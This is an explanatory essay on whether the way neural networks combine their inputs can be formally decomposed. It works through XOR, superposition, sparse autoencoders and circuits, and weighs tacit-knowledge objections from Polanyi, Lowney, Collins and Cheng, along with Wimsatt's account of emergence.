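# Can the way neural networks integrate their inputs be formalised without losing what is to be explained?

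## What it means for a network to combine its inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small arithmetic units. Engineers choose how to arrange the units, and training on examples sets the numbers inside them. In nearly every useful case, the output depends on several inputs taken jointly. For example, the word "not" changes how the next word affects the meaning of a sentence, and a dark pixel may belong to an eye or to a tyre, depending on the pixels round it. *Integration* is the learned dependence of a network's output on several inputs, or several internal features, taken jointly.

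Interpretability research tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. It usually does this by *decomposition*, which means describing a network as a set of parts and a rule for how they combine. Critics, some of whom start from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge (skill that people have but cannot fully put into words), object that decomposition discards the features it was meant to explain, because those features belong to several parts together rather than to any one of them. To judge this objection, the reader needs to know what the parts are and how they combine in a case small enough to check by hand.

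### Units, layers, attention and training

Neural networks are built from units, or neurons. Jurafsky and Martin (2024) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant called the *bias*, and passes the total through a non-linear function. In their example, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the bias is 0.5, and the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives a total of 0.87. The sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns this into 0.70, the unit's *activation*. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with the input. Another common non-linear function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

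Units are arranged in *layers*, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as inputs. Without the non-linear step, a stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum, and the effect of changing one input would never depend on the other inputs.

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are *transformers*, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and alternate ordinary layers with *attention* layers. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Language Modeling, Transformers* describe the query as the information the current token needs, the key as a summary of the information a token offers, and the value as the information itself. The model compares a token's query with the keys to get a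 set of proportions, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by those proportions. O'Connor (2025), in *Transformers (II)*, illustrates the need for this with the word "bank", which can mean the side of a pond or river or a financial institution, depending on the surrounding words.

Transformers also have a structure that looks suited to decomposition. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*. (This is unrelated to the *residual* of an explanation, which is what remains of the network's activations or behaviour after subtracting the explanation.) In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the total at any layer as the initial representation of the text plus everything the layers have added so far. The contributions add up exactly, but most of them still depend on many inputs at once, because each layer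 computes its contribution from the total that earlier layers left, and attention multiplies each value by a weight that depends on how well its key matches the query.

Training usually begins with random weights. A program compares the network's output on an example with the right answer, which for a language model is the next token of a real text. It then works backwards through the layers to find which way each weight should move to shrink the error, shifts all the weights slightly, and repeats this over a huge number of examples. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only this process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. They cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a method based on Fourier transforms, rather than the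 carrying that people would use. Researchers worked out this method only afterwards.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Ideally, each neuron would represent one concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active whenever the current word is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher alters it. Many neurons instead respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a condition known as polysemanticity. Researchers have therefore turned to *features*, properties of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly. In a much-discussed example, researchers can push a language model towards or away from refusing a request by adding or subtracting a single direction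 in the residual stream. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not mean the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

A layer uses *superposition* when it represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two on/off features share one number. Suppose the number is 1 if a text is in French, −1 if it mentions a dog, and 0 if neither holds. A ReLU applied to the number recovers the first property, and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second. This fails only for a French text that mentions a dog, where the two values cancel and the number is 0, as it is for a text with neither property. If each property occurs independently in one text out of a hundred, only one text in ten thousand has both. Three features can share a plane as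 directions 120 degrees apart. The same kind of decoder perfectly recovers any one of them that occurs alone, but all three at equal strength sum to zero. Superposition therefore causes errors only on inputs where features occur together, and few errors overall if such inputs are rare.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small two-layer network for undoing superposition, trained on activations recorded at one place in the model. The encoder turns each pattern of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the pattern as a sum of a few directions, each scaled by its number. To interpret a direction, people or other models look at the texts on which it is strongest. Sharkey and colleagues report one case in which a single direction tracked the grammatical acceptability of sentences more accurately than the test set's official labels, but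 say that more often no small set of directions captures the concept a researcher wants. The decoder only adds its directions together. Whether their effects on the model's behaviour also add is a separate question, which Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) take up in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*.

Features are the things a network represents, and a *circuit* is a set of connected components that does a particular job. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero (in the sparsest models, about one in a thousand survives). They then searched for the fewest components that could still carry out a given task. One circuit, with only 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that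 opened it. An early layer computes two numbers from the opening mark. The detector is positive for either kind of mark, and the classifier is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value, and so copies the kind of mark to the place where the text must close. The head needs both numbers because the detector lets it pick out the right position and the classifier supplies what it copies.

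Researchers support such a claim with *ablation*, in which they remove a component, or freeze its activation at its average value, and measure how the output changes. When Gao and colleagues froze everything outside their circuits, the models still performed the tasks. When they ablated only the few nodes inside, performance dropped severely. The circuits are thus sufficient for those tasks, and the models need them.

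### Three functions of two inputs

Integration is easier to see in a network with only two inputs, *a* and *b*, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). The separate effect of an input is the change in output when it alone is turned on. The *interaction* is the joint effect of turning on both inputs minus the sum of their separate effects.

| Function | Neither on | Only *a* on | Only *b* on | Both on | Sum of separate effects | Interaction |
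|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: 2a + 3b | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mixed: 2a + 3b + 4ab | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| XOR: 1 if exactly one input is on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

For the additive function, two experiments are enough to determine the effects of both inputs, separately and together. Turning *a* on adds 2 to the output whether or not *b* is on, turning *b* on adds 3, and turning both on adds exactly 5.

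In the mixed function, *a* adds 2 to the output when *b* is off and 6 when *b* is on, so we can't say how much *a* contributes without specifying *b*. Adding the effects of each input alone gives 2 + 3 = 5, which is 4 less than the true output of 9. Ablation overestimates the total instead. With both inputs on, removing *a* lowers the output by 6 and removing *b* lowers it by 7, and these sum to 13, which is 4 too many. In general, the interaction is f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0). It is the same whether we start with both inputs off or both on, although the separate effects differ.

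XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the extreme case. The separate effects of its inputs add up to 2, a value the function never takes. Turning *a* on raises the output by 1 if *b* is off and lowers it by 1 if *b* is on, so its average effect over the four cases is zero, and the same is true of *b*. The best any weighted sum of the two inputs can do is output one half every time. Knowing only *a* reveals nothing about the output, a situation information theorists describe as synergy.

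Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit with an on/off output cannot compute XOR. Suppose the unit outputs 1 when w₁a + w₂b + c is above zero. XOR requires c ≤ 0 (neither input on), w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0 (one on), and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0 (both on). Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + c > −c ≥ 0, which contradicts the last condition. Three units in two layers can compute XOR. Jurafsky and Martin present a solution in which one hidden unit computes ReLU(a + b), another computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and the output unit subtracts twice the second from the first. When one input is on, the hidden units output 1 and 0, so the network outputs 1; when both are on, they output 2 and 1, so the network outputs 0.

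The unit ReLU(a + b − 1) is active only when both inputs are on. The mixed function uses the same unit, since for on/off inputs it equals 2a + 3b + 4·ReLU(a + b − 1). In both networks, the integration happens in this unit. XOR is a weighted sum of the two hidden units, although no weighted sum of *a* and *b* can produce it. Whether a joint effect is additive therefore depends on the choice of parts, and showing that the obvious parts fail to add up does not show that no parts would.

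### A complete description that nobody understands

A network's weights, together with the arithmetic for using them, are a complete formal description of it, so if formalising a network meant only writing it down exactly, the question would already be settled. For many networks, anyone can get a copy of this description. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that the Beijing company Moonshot AI published all 2.8 trillion parameters (weights and biases) of its Kimi K3 in July 2026. About 50 billion of them take part in processing each token, according to *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026). SBS's *City-Sized Minds* (2026) estimates that a 200-billion-parameter model printed in ordinary type would cover about 46 square miles of paper, and at that rate Kimi K3 would cover about 640.

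Lillicrap and Kording (2019) described the puzzle in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, before models grew so large. Fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and practitioners understand those lines well. After training, they can also inspect every weight and activation. Yet they cannot explain how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that they lack a compact explanation. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, and any short list leaves out much that would improve play.

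They doubt that compact descriptions of the most capable networks exist. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, whereas much of what a network learns consists of peculiarities, such as that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that one famous song has red ones. No principle generates such facts, so none can replace the weights that store them. This is a strong argument against summarising everything a network knows, but a weaker one against describing how it carries out a particular task.

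One task that Gao and colleagues studied is closing a Python list, which takes one bracket or two depending on whether the list sits inside another. The model's circuit for this task works out the depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Anyone who knows this can predict that a long list will dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A full list of the weights contains the same fact, but nobody would have worked it out from them.

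How a network was built also affects how much a reader can learn from its weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, while the same is not true of ordinary dense models. A dense model's weights still describe it just as exactly. However, Gao and colleagues call the sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

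### What the disagreement is about

The dispute, then, concerns descriptions that are short and structured enough to understand, and it runs together three questions that have separate answers.

An experimenter can test whether a network integrates its inputs by changing them separately and together and looking for an interaction. Any network that computes XOR integrates its inputs, and so does every useful language model.

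In principle, the way a network integrates its inputs can always be written as a sum of parts. Any function of two on/off inputs, *a* and *b*, is the sum of a constant, a term for *a*, a term for *b* and a term for the pair. XOR, for example, is a + b − 2ab. But the number of terms doubles with each further input. A function of sixteen on/off features can require 65,536 terms, only 137 of which involve two features or fewer. The sum is manageable only if the remaining terms are small enough to ignore, or if a better choice of parts would make them unnecessary. Only measurement on real networks can show whether either is true.

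The critics ask whether formalising how a network integrates its inputs loses anything that needed explaining. Showing that a network integrates does not prove them right, since a formula can contain a term for a pair of inputs. Nor does finding a short formula that fits the data refute them, because the formula may match the outputs without describing how the network computes them. For example, the formula a + b − 2ab and the three-unit XOR network agree on all four on/off inputs, but the network never multiplies *a* by *b*. When both inputs are one half, the formula gives 0.5 and the network gives 1. An explanation can thus match a network's outputs on every input tested and still misdescribe its internal steps. *Faithfulness*, the closeness of an explanation to the network it explains, has to cover both outputs and internal steps.

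## The argument that analysing an integrated skill destroys it

Polanyi used "integration" to mean a person relying on many clues at once to perceive or do a single thing. He argued that people who turn their attention to the clues lose hold of what they were perceiving or doing. Some philosophers have since applied this argument to neural networks, where integration means that an output depends on several inputs jointly. Much of the argument depends on a person doing the integrating.

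### Attending from the clues to the whole

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) observes that we see a hand moving in front of our eyes as one constant hand, although its apparent colour, shape and size keep changing. We can do this because perception also draws on clues such as the surroundings at the edge of vision and signals from the eye muscles and inner ear. When people look at their own finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper, which hides the surroundings, the finger seems to swell as it comes nearer. The surroundings normally help keep its apparent size constant, even though people are not looking at them. Polanyi called awareness of such clues *subsidiary* and awareness of the thing they help us perceive *focal*. He called the act of attending from the clues to the whole *tacit knowing*.

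He found the same structure in skills. Someone learning to feel their way in the dark with a stick first notices it jerking against their palm, but with practice feels its tip touching things. We can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. In *The Tacit Dimension*, published the same year, Polanyi summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi cited an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed a person nonsense syllables and gave an electric shock after certain ones. The person soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but could not say which syllables they were. The experiment supports a claim about what people can report, but it does not show that the knowledge cannot be described, because the experimenters had a full list of the syllables.

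Tacit knowledge is also easy to disrupt. Pianists who concentrate on their fingers can paralyse their movements, and a word loses its meaning for someone who repeats it while listening closely to the sound. Polanyi argued in 1962 that focusing wholly on a part destroys the meaning it has within the whole. We cannot examine a thing for its own sake while relying on it to perceive something else.

This principle concerns one person's attention at one time. It leaves open whether somebody else, with a slow-motion camera, could describe the pianist's finger movements completely. Polanyi imagines a physiologist who has mapped everything that happens in the eyes and brain of a man looking at something. The physiologist does not see what the man sees, because the physiologist looks at the events in the brain, whereas the man attends through them to the world. Polanyi compares the man to someone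 admiring the moons of Jupiter through a telescope, and the physiologist to someone observing the laws of optics at work in it. The person studying the optics can describe them correctly without seeing the moons. Since Polanyi stipulates that the physiologist's map is complete, the physiologist lacks an experience, not part of the account of how the eye and brain work. A researcher who studies a neural network is in the same position as the physiologist.

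Polanyi treats cycling in the same way. To stay upright, a rider who tips to one side must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed and inversely proportional to the angle of tilt. Polanyi accepts this formula, but nobody learns to ride by memorising it, and he calls such knowledge ineffectual unless the rider has it tacitly.

### What Polanyi granted about machines

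In *The Tacit Dimension* Polanyi goes further. He warns that close scrutiny of the parts can destroy our understanding of a whole, but adds that we can often repair the damage by stating explicitly how the parts are related. Where this is feasible, he says, the explicit account goes far beyond tacit understanding. He gives the example of a machine, which someone can use skilfully without knowing exactly how it works, but which an engineer understands much more deeply. An explicit account still does not replace the skill, since studying the theory of the motor car does not teach anyone to drive. That limit matters little here, because interpretability researchers want the engineer's kind of understanding, not the network's skill.

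Polanyi did insist that this understanding is more than physics. Physical laws govern every part of a watch, but nobody could learn from those laws alone that the watch is for telling the time. He describes machines as under dual control, meaning that the laws of physics leave some conditions open and the machine's operating principles settle them. For neural networks, this counts against a list of weights as an explanation but in favour of circuits. When Gao and colleagues labelled two numbers in their quotation-mark circuit the detector and the classifier, they described parts by the jobs they do together, which is how Polanyi thought people understand a watch.

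Polanyi's broadest claim is that trying to formalise all knowledge, leaving nothing tacit, is self-defeating. In *The Tacit Dimension* he gives the example of a frog. Anyone who wants a mathematical theory of the frog must first be able to recognise a frog, and the theory has meaning only because people keep applying it to the animal they recognise. Interpretability does depend on this kind of tacit judgement. A researcher who labels an SAE direction "French" after looking at the texts on which it is strongest recognises French without consulting a rule. But chemists and astronomers rely on the same kind of judgement, and Polanyi meant his claim to cover all knowledge, so it gives no reason to think that neural networks resist formal description more than planets do.

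### Lowney's extension to neural networks

Polanyi thought of computers as machines that carry out explicitly specified operations, and he rejected the idea that thought consists of such operations. The philosopher Charles Lowney thinks that neural networks, which learn from examples, are much closer to tacit knowing. His argument in *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) can be set out in five steps:

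1. In tacit knowing, a person integrates clues into a joint meaning that none of the clues has by itself.
2. A neural network has a similar structure, in which the inputs are like clues and the output is like their joint meaning.
3. The step from clues to joint meaning is irreversible. Anyone who turns back to examine the clues has to rely on other clues to do so, and inevitably misses some.
4. The hidden layers, which lie between a network's inputs and its outputs, are too tangled for anyone to decompose.
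5. Therefore nobody can reduce a complex neural network, any more than a bodily skill, to an explicit account of its parts.

The comparison between inputs and clues fits any network that computes something like XOR, but it does not show that an account in terms of parts must fail. Lowney's own illustration is a 2020 portrait of the American civil-rights campaigner Ida B. Wells, which the artist Helen Marshall composed from many small historical images. Viewers who examine the images one by one lose sight of Wells. Yet a list of the images and their positions describes the portrait completely, and a printer could follow it to produce a picture in which people see her. The list needs the positions because the images alone do not determine the face. An account in terms of parts likewise needs a rule for combining them, and a decomposition, as interpretability researchers use the word, includes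 one.

The step is irreversible only if there is someone who attends. Attending to the fingers disturbs the playing because the same pianist does both. Recording a network's activations does not disturb them, because with the same input and settings the network computes the same numbers whether or not anyone records them. (A transformer's attention layers compute weighted sums and share only a name with what Polanyi meant by attention.) Lowney himself holds that machines model this structure without experiencing it. In *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, a June talk, Lowney (2026) says that people and other animals differ from machines because they dwell in their bodies and experience the movement from clues to meaning. If so, the network contains no attention that analysis could disturb.

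The point about attention applies partly to the researcher's own understanding. A researcher working through a diagram of forty components may lose track of what they do together. Mathematicians have the same trouble with long proofs and programmers with large programs, and they cope by checking the pieces separately and then testing the whole. The difficulty makes explanation laborious, and may make some explanations too long to be useful, but it doesn't make them impossible.

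Lowney also gives a version of the argument that does not rest on attention. He says the concepts people use to describe a network's behaviour do not quite fit the underlying processing (a mismatch the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky called a dimension shift), so rules stated in those concepts keep needing exceptions. This claim is about the network, and researchers can test it by counting the exceptions.

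The claim that hidden layers are too tangled to decompose is also about the network, and it is false as a general statement. Two short formulas describe both hidden units of the XOR network, and researchers have worked out how a small transformer does modular addition. The claim is mostly true of the largest models at present, but Lowney's conclusion requires that nobody could decompose them, which current research cannot establish. Training also affects how tangled a network is, as the weight-sparse models show.

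Lowney's argument thus combines two obstacles, neither of which shows that there is a network whose causes nobody could ever state. Irreversibility is an obstacle in principle, but it lies in a person's attention. The other obstacle is that the network's causes are tangled, which is a matter of degree.

Lowney also bases his claim that networks are irreducible on Polanyi's idea of dual control. He points out that we could not tell from a complete physical description of a steam engine whether it was working or broken. He accepts that even a sieve is irreducible in this sense. But the size of a sieve's holes still explains how it sorts stones. Lowney is arguing against the view that physics and chemistry account for everything about minds and machines, and an interpretability researcher can reject that view too.

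In the June talk, Lowney calls the recent success of neural networks a strong validation of Polanyi. Networks that learned from examples have succeeded at tasks where programmers' explicit rules had failed, which supports the view that a skill need not be acquired as a set of instructions. But their success is no evidence either way about whether anyone can describe the skill after a network has acquired it.

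### Collins on what a machine can do

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, reached a very different conclusion in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), which distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is unspoken only by accident, for example because no apprentice has asked the right question. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, depends on the body. Collective tacit knowledge, such as when it is appropriate to laugh at a joke, comes from living in a society. Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge are explicable in principle. He argues that one way to explicate a skill is to build a machine that performs it, since people can then take the machine apart and state how its parts produce the result. He counts neural networks among such machines, on the grounds that training them resembles conditioning an animal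 and that ordinary digital computers can run them. In his view, only collective tacit knowledge resists explication, and he did not think that existing machines had it.

Collins infers from a machine's performance of a skill that the skill has been explained, which works for machines that somebody designed part by part. Engineers who write the balancing equations for a bicycle-riding robot have to understand balance well enough to write them. The makers of a trained network write only the training procedure, so the network's success does not show that they understand the skill. Collins later added a condition that makes his argument harder to apply to networks. In a 2011 exchange with Lowney in the journal of the Polanyi Society, he wrote that building a machine makes a skill explicit because nobody would build one without being able to use or interpret it. People now build and use networks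 whose inner workings they cannot interpret. His argument still supports the claim that every skill a machine performs has a complete causal description, but for a neural network that description is the weights, which nobody understands.

Lowney replies to Collins on other grounds. He argues that conditioning makes a response more probable without fixing it, so a dog that has learned to sit can still face a difficult decision when a rabbit runs past. He adds that anyone can write down a finished performance as a series of steps, but the steps leave out the alternatives the body tried and the way a skilled person adapts to something new. He also argues that a working model on a digital computer may lack features of the thing it models, just as a rock whirled on a string reproduces some features of the earth's orbit but not others.

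His point about flattening is a good one, because a record of everything a network did on one input does not show what it would do on another. The remedy is an account of the mechanism that covers other inputs too, as Gao and colleagues' account of bracket-closing does for long lists. The dog example shows that trained behaviour depends on circumstances, but a description of the dog can include how it reacts to rabbits. The example of the rock on a string shows that a network may be an incomplete model of a person, but that does not prevent us from explaining the network.

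Lowney raised a serious objection to his own view in a note to his side of the Polanyi Society exchange. If a digital process can reproduce a continuous one, the joint meaning might be fully analysable into parts and rules. This is debatable for human skill, but it plainly holds for an artificial network on a digital computer, which already consists of digital numbers and rules for combining them.

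### Cheng's argument from expert systems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, as Lowney recalls, held that computers would never drive cars, because driving rests on skills that nobody can set out as explicit instructions. Cars now drive themselves. Programmers had no need to write the skill down, since networks could learn much of it from examples. Quan Cheng of Tsinghua University uses the contrast between written rules and learned networks to argue that nobody can fully explain the networks either. The argument in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) concerns large language models (LLMs) and has six steps:

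1. Assume that someone can fully explain an LLM.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that completely describes the model's behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is functionally equivalent to an expert system, a program of if–then rules that its builders obtained by interviewing specialists.
4. Experience since the 1980s, when expert systems dominated AI research, has shown that they are strictly weaker than LLMs.
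5. So the set of rules cannot cover everything the LLM can do.
6. This contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of LLMs are exactly those that human-readable rules cannot capture.

The definition of a full explanation in step 2 leaves out most of what scientists call explanation. The Fourier method in the modular-addition network and the averaging in the bracket circuit are explanations, and neither is a list of if–then rules. Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the discrete tools that people think with, along with ordinary language and logic. If formulas are allowed as rules, a set of rules can be far richer than an expert system, and step 3 fails. If they are not allowed, the argument shows at most that if–then rules are inadequate, and a formula may still explain the skill.

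Step 4 moves from the rule systems that people have built to all possible ones. Expert systems were weak partly for Polanyi's reason, that specialists could not tell interviewers everything they knew. Researchers who study a network can measure it directly, so they may find rules that no specialist would have mentioned. An LLM's weights, with the arithmetic for using them, are themselves a set of rules that matches the LLM on every input. Rules as such are therefore not weaker than LLMs, although these particular rules are no use as an explanation. Cheng would need to show that no set of rules short enough to understand could match an LLM, and the history of expert systems does not show that.

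The argument also proves too much. People wrote the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But if we replace "LLM" with "chess program", the argument would show that nobody could fully explain Deep Blue, because it played far better than earlier chess programs built from rules.

Cheng's reason for expecting the obstacle to be permanent comes from the story of Cook Ding, a master butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for the butcher's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he applied a moment ago, and so on. Collins thought that people cannot use an explicit account of such skills because they cannot compute fast enough, but Cheng holds that no such account can be written, because every variable continuously affects the others.

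Rules that treat one variable at a time cannot capture coupling of this kind, for the same reason that a weighted sum of inputs cannot compute XOR. But a formula can capture it, as Newton's law of gravitation does when it expresses in one line how every planet continuously pulls on every other. Cheng cites research that treats skilled movement as a dynamical system, and researchers write such systems as differential equations, which describe variables that change together. Solving these equations can be very hard, and using them to predict the system can be harder still, but neither difficulty prevents researchers from writing them down.

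Cheng also denies that an LLM could explain itself, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with effectively stated rules and enough arithmetic has statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. This does not prevent a system from containing a complete description of itself. For example, programmers can write programs that print their own source code.

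More modest versions of Cheng's thesis are defensible. Cheng reports a 2025 theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than the model it explains must be wrong on some inputs. This would rule out an explanation that is both simple and perfect, but would leave open how often simple explanations fail and whether the failures matter. Cheng also grants that interpretability is valuable for finding local causes and reducing dangerous blind spots.

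### A memory that ranks only while it makes errors

Unlike these arguments, *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal system in which making something explicit demonstrably destroys it. The system, VaCoAl, is a computer memory that stores and retrieves records with two simple operations on strings of bits, XOR and shifting. It isn't a trained neural network, and the researchers chose it because they can inspect its every operation.

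VaCoAl divides each item into blocks and gives every block an address in its own table. It retrieves items by a vote among the blocks, and the proportion that agree is the confidence score. Sometimes two items collide at the same address. The memory can repair every collision, so that all the blocks agree and the score is exactly 1, or it can let the affected blocks abstain, which lowers the score to slightly below 1. When it follows a chain of records, it multiplies the scores from each step.

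Chuma and colleagues applied this to records of which scholars taught which others, containing 25.5 million paths from teacher to student. With collisions tolerated, each step scored about 0.997, so a lineage of three steps scores 0.991 and one of ten steps scores 0.970. Direct lineages therefore rank above roundabout ones, although nobody stored a rule to that effect. The search can keep only a limited number of candidates, so the scores also determine which scholars remain in the search. Leibniz came second in this ranking, but dropped to twentieth when the memory repaired every collision and fell back on alphabetical-style order.

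In the lemma, a lineage's score is the product of the scores of its steps. If every step is recorded exactly, and so scores 1, every lineage also scores 1. A single run therefore cannot both record every step exactly and rank the lineages. Chuma and colleagues compare this with Polanyi's pianist, who loses his skill while he attends to his fingers and regains it when he stops attending to them.

From this they distinguish two ways in which information can affect what a system does without the system being able to state it. Information is *contingently tacit* if a new kind of question could reveal it without changing how the system runs. For instance, the teaching records have an hourglass shape around Leibniz, with an average of 5.3 paths per person before him and 53.4 after him. No single record contains this fact, but counting paths reveals it, and it remains when the memory repairs its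 collisions. Information is *regime-bound* if stating it requires running the system in a different way that destroys the information. They classify the preference for direct lineages as regime-bound. They also discuss AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its estimates of who is winning might be regime-bound, but they present this as an illustration and not a finding.

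The lemma is correct, but it shows less than the comparison with the pianist suggests. Repairing the collisions erases the ranking because it changes how the memory works, but the collisions can be described without affecting the ranking. A program could log every vote, and so record all the numbers that produced the ranking, while the memory went on tolerating collisions and ranking as before. Chuma and colleagues say that the system can report how strongly its blocks agreed and which ones dissented. They also state the preference as a law, which predicts a score of 0.997^56, or about 0.85, after 56 generations. The measured score was about 0.905, and they attribute the gap to stronger paths being more likely to survive that long. So even in the case they built to demonstrate the loss, a one-line formula describes how the steps combine.

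Their distinction is nevertheless useful for trained networks, because it separates methods that change a network from methods that don't. Recording activations doesn't change the network, so whatever a better recording could reveal is only contingently tacit. Training a new weight-sparse model, as Gao and colleagues did, produces a different network. If an ability depends on dense weights, the sparse model will lack it, and studying that model's circuits could not explain the ability.

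## Four meanings of holistic, and whether each rules out analysis by parts

Polanyi's argument depends on a person's attention. Other critics call the network itself holistic, a claim that researchers can test. But the word covers four separate claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

Three simple systems help to tell the claims apart. The first is a heap of stones, considered only for its weight. The second is a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits by sending both to each of two logic gates. The XOR gate outputs the sum digit, and the AND gate, which is on only when both inputs are on, outputs the carry digit. For 1 + 1, the carry digit is 1 and the sum digit is 0, giving 10, which is two in binary. The third is a *distributed* network, which represents each thing as a pattern across many neurons and uses each neuron in many patterns.

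| Claim | Heap's weight | Half adder | Distributed network | What the claim rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-additive: the joint effect of the parts differs from the sum of their separate effects | No | Yes | Yes | Explaining the whole by adding up its parts |
| Context-dependent: a part differs from one whole to another | No | No | Yes | Giving each part one fixed meaning |
| Causally inseparable: nobody can alter what one part does without altering what the others do | No | No | To some degree | Giving each part a job, if the inseparability is complete |
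| Higher-level: the property appears only in a description of the whole | No | Yes | Yes | Explaining the property in low-level terms alone |

### Effects that do not add up

The non-additive claim is old. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces it to John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1843 that the influences of a living thing's elements do not simply add together. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt made the idea precise by asking when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions for a property of a system to be a mere aggregate:

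1. Rearranging the parts, or exchanging them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
2. Adding or removing parts changes at most its amount.
3. Taking the system apart and putting it together again in different groupings leaves it unchanged.
4. The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing it.

Wimsatt calls a property emergent if it fails any of these conditions. The weight of a heap of stones meets all four, since we can shuffle the stones or weigh them in batches and get the same total. Few other properties do. The heap's stability fails because it depends on how the stones are arranged. Even volume can fail, because salt water takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately.

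The half adder fails too. If we exchange its gates, 1 + 0 comes out as 10, or two. If we remove the AND gate, 1 + 1 comes out as 0. Each output also has an interaction, −2 for the sum digit and 1 for the carry digit. Yet the two gates and their wiring fully explain the circuit's output for all four possible inputs. Wimsatt makes the same point with an electronic oscillator built from a coil, a capacitor, a resistor and a voltage source. None of these components oscillates alone, but engineers can derive the frequency and amplitude of the whole from the components' properties and connections. Wimsatt concludes that emergence in this sense is compatible with explaining a system by its parts. A critic who shows that a network's effects are not additive has therefore shown that it is more like a circuit than a heap, which interpretability researchers already assume when they look for circuits.

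Additivity also depends on which property we consider. A half adder outputs a number equal to twice its carry digit plus its sum digit. The interaction between the inputs is 1 for the carry digit and −2 for the sum digit, so for the number it is 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. The number is therefore additive, although neither digit is.

Wimsatt warns that people often see additivity where there is little. When amplifiers are connected in a chain, their amplifications multiply, so their order makes no difference, and on a logarithmic scale such as decibels they add. But this holds only for a chain, and only within the limited range where each real amplifier multiplies every signal by the same amount. Researchers who find that small changes to a network's activations have additive effects risk the same mistake, because almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over a short enough range.

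Wimsatt borrows a distinction from the biologist Richard Levins that fits the three test systems. In an aggregate system, such as the heap, the properties of the whole are totals or averages over the parts. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit like the half adder, the wiring matters, but we can learn everything about each part by studying it alone. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together, and it may be hard even to decide what they are. Trained networks resemble evolved systems, since training adjusts all the weights together. If some feature of networks blocks analysis by parts, the half adder must lack that feature.

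### Parts that change with context

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thinking requires parts that stay the same from one thought to another. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, we should expect this if both thoughts are built from the same parts, and a network without such parts would leave it unexplained.

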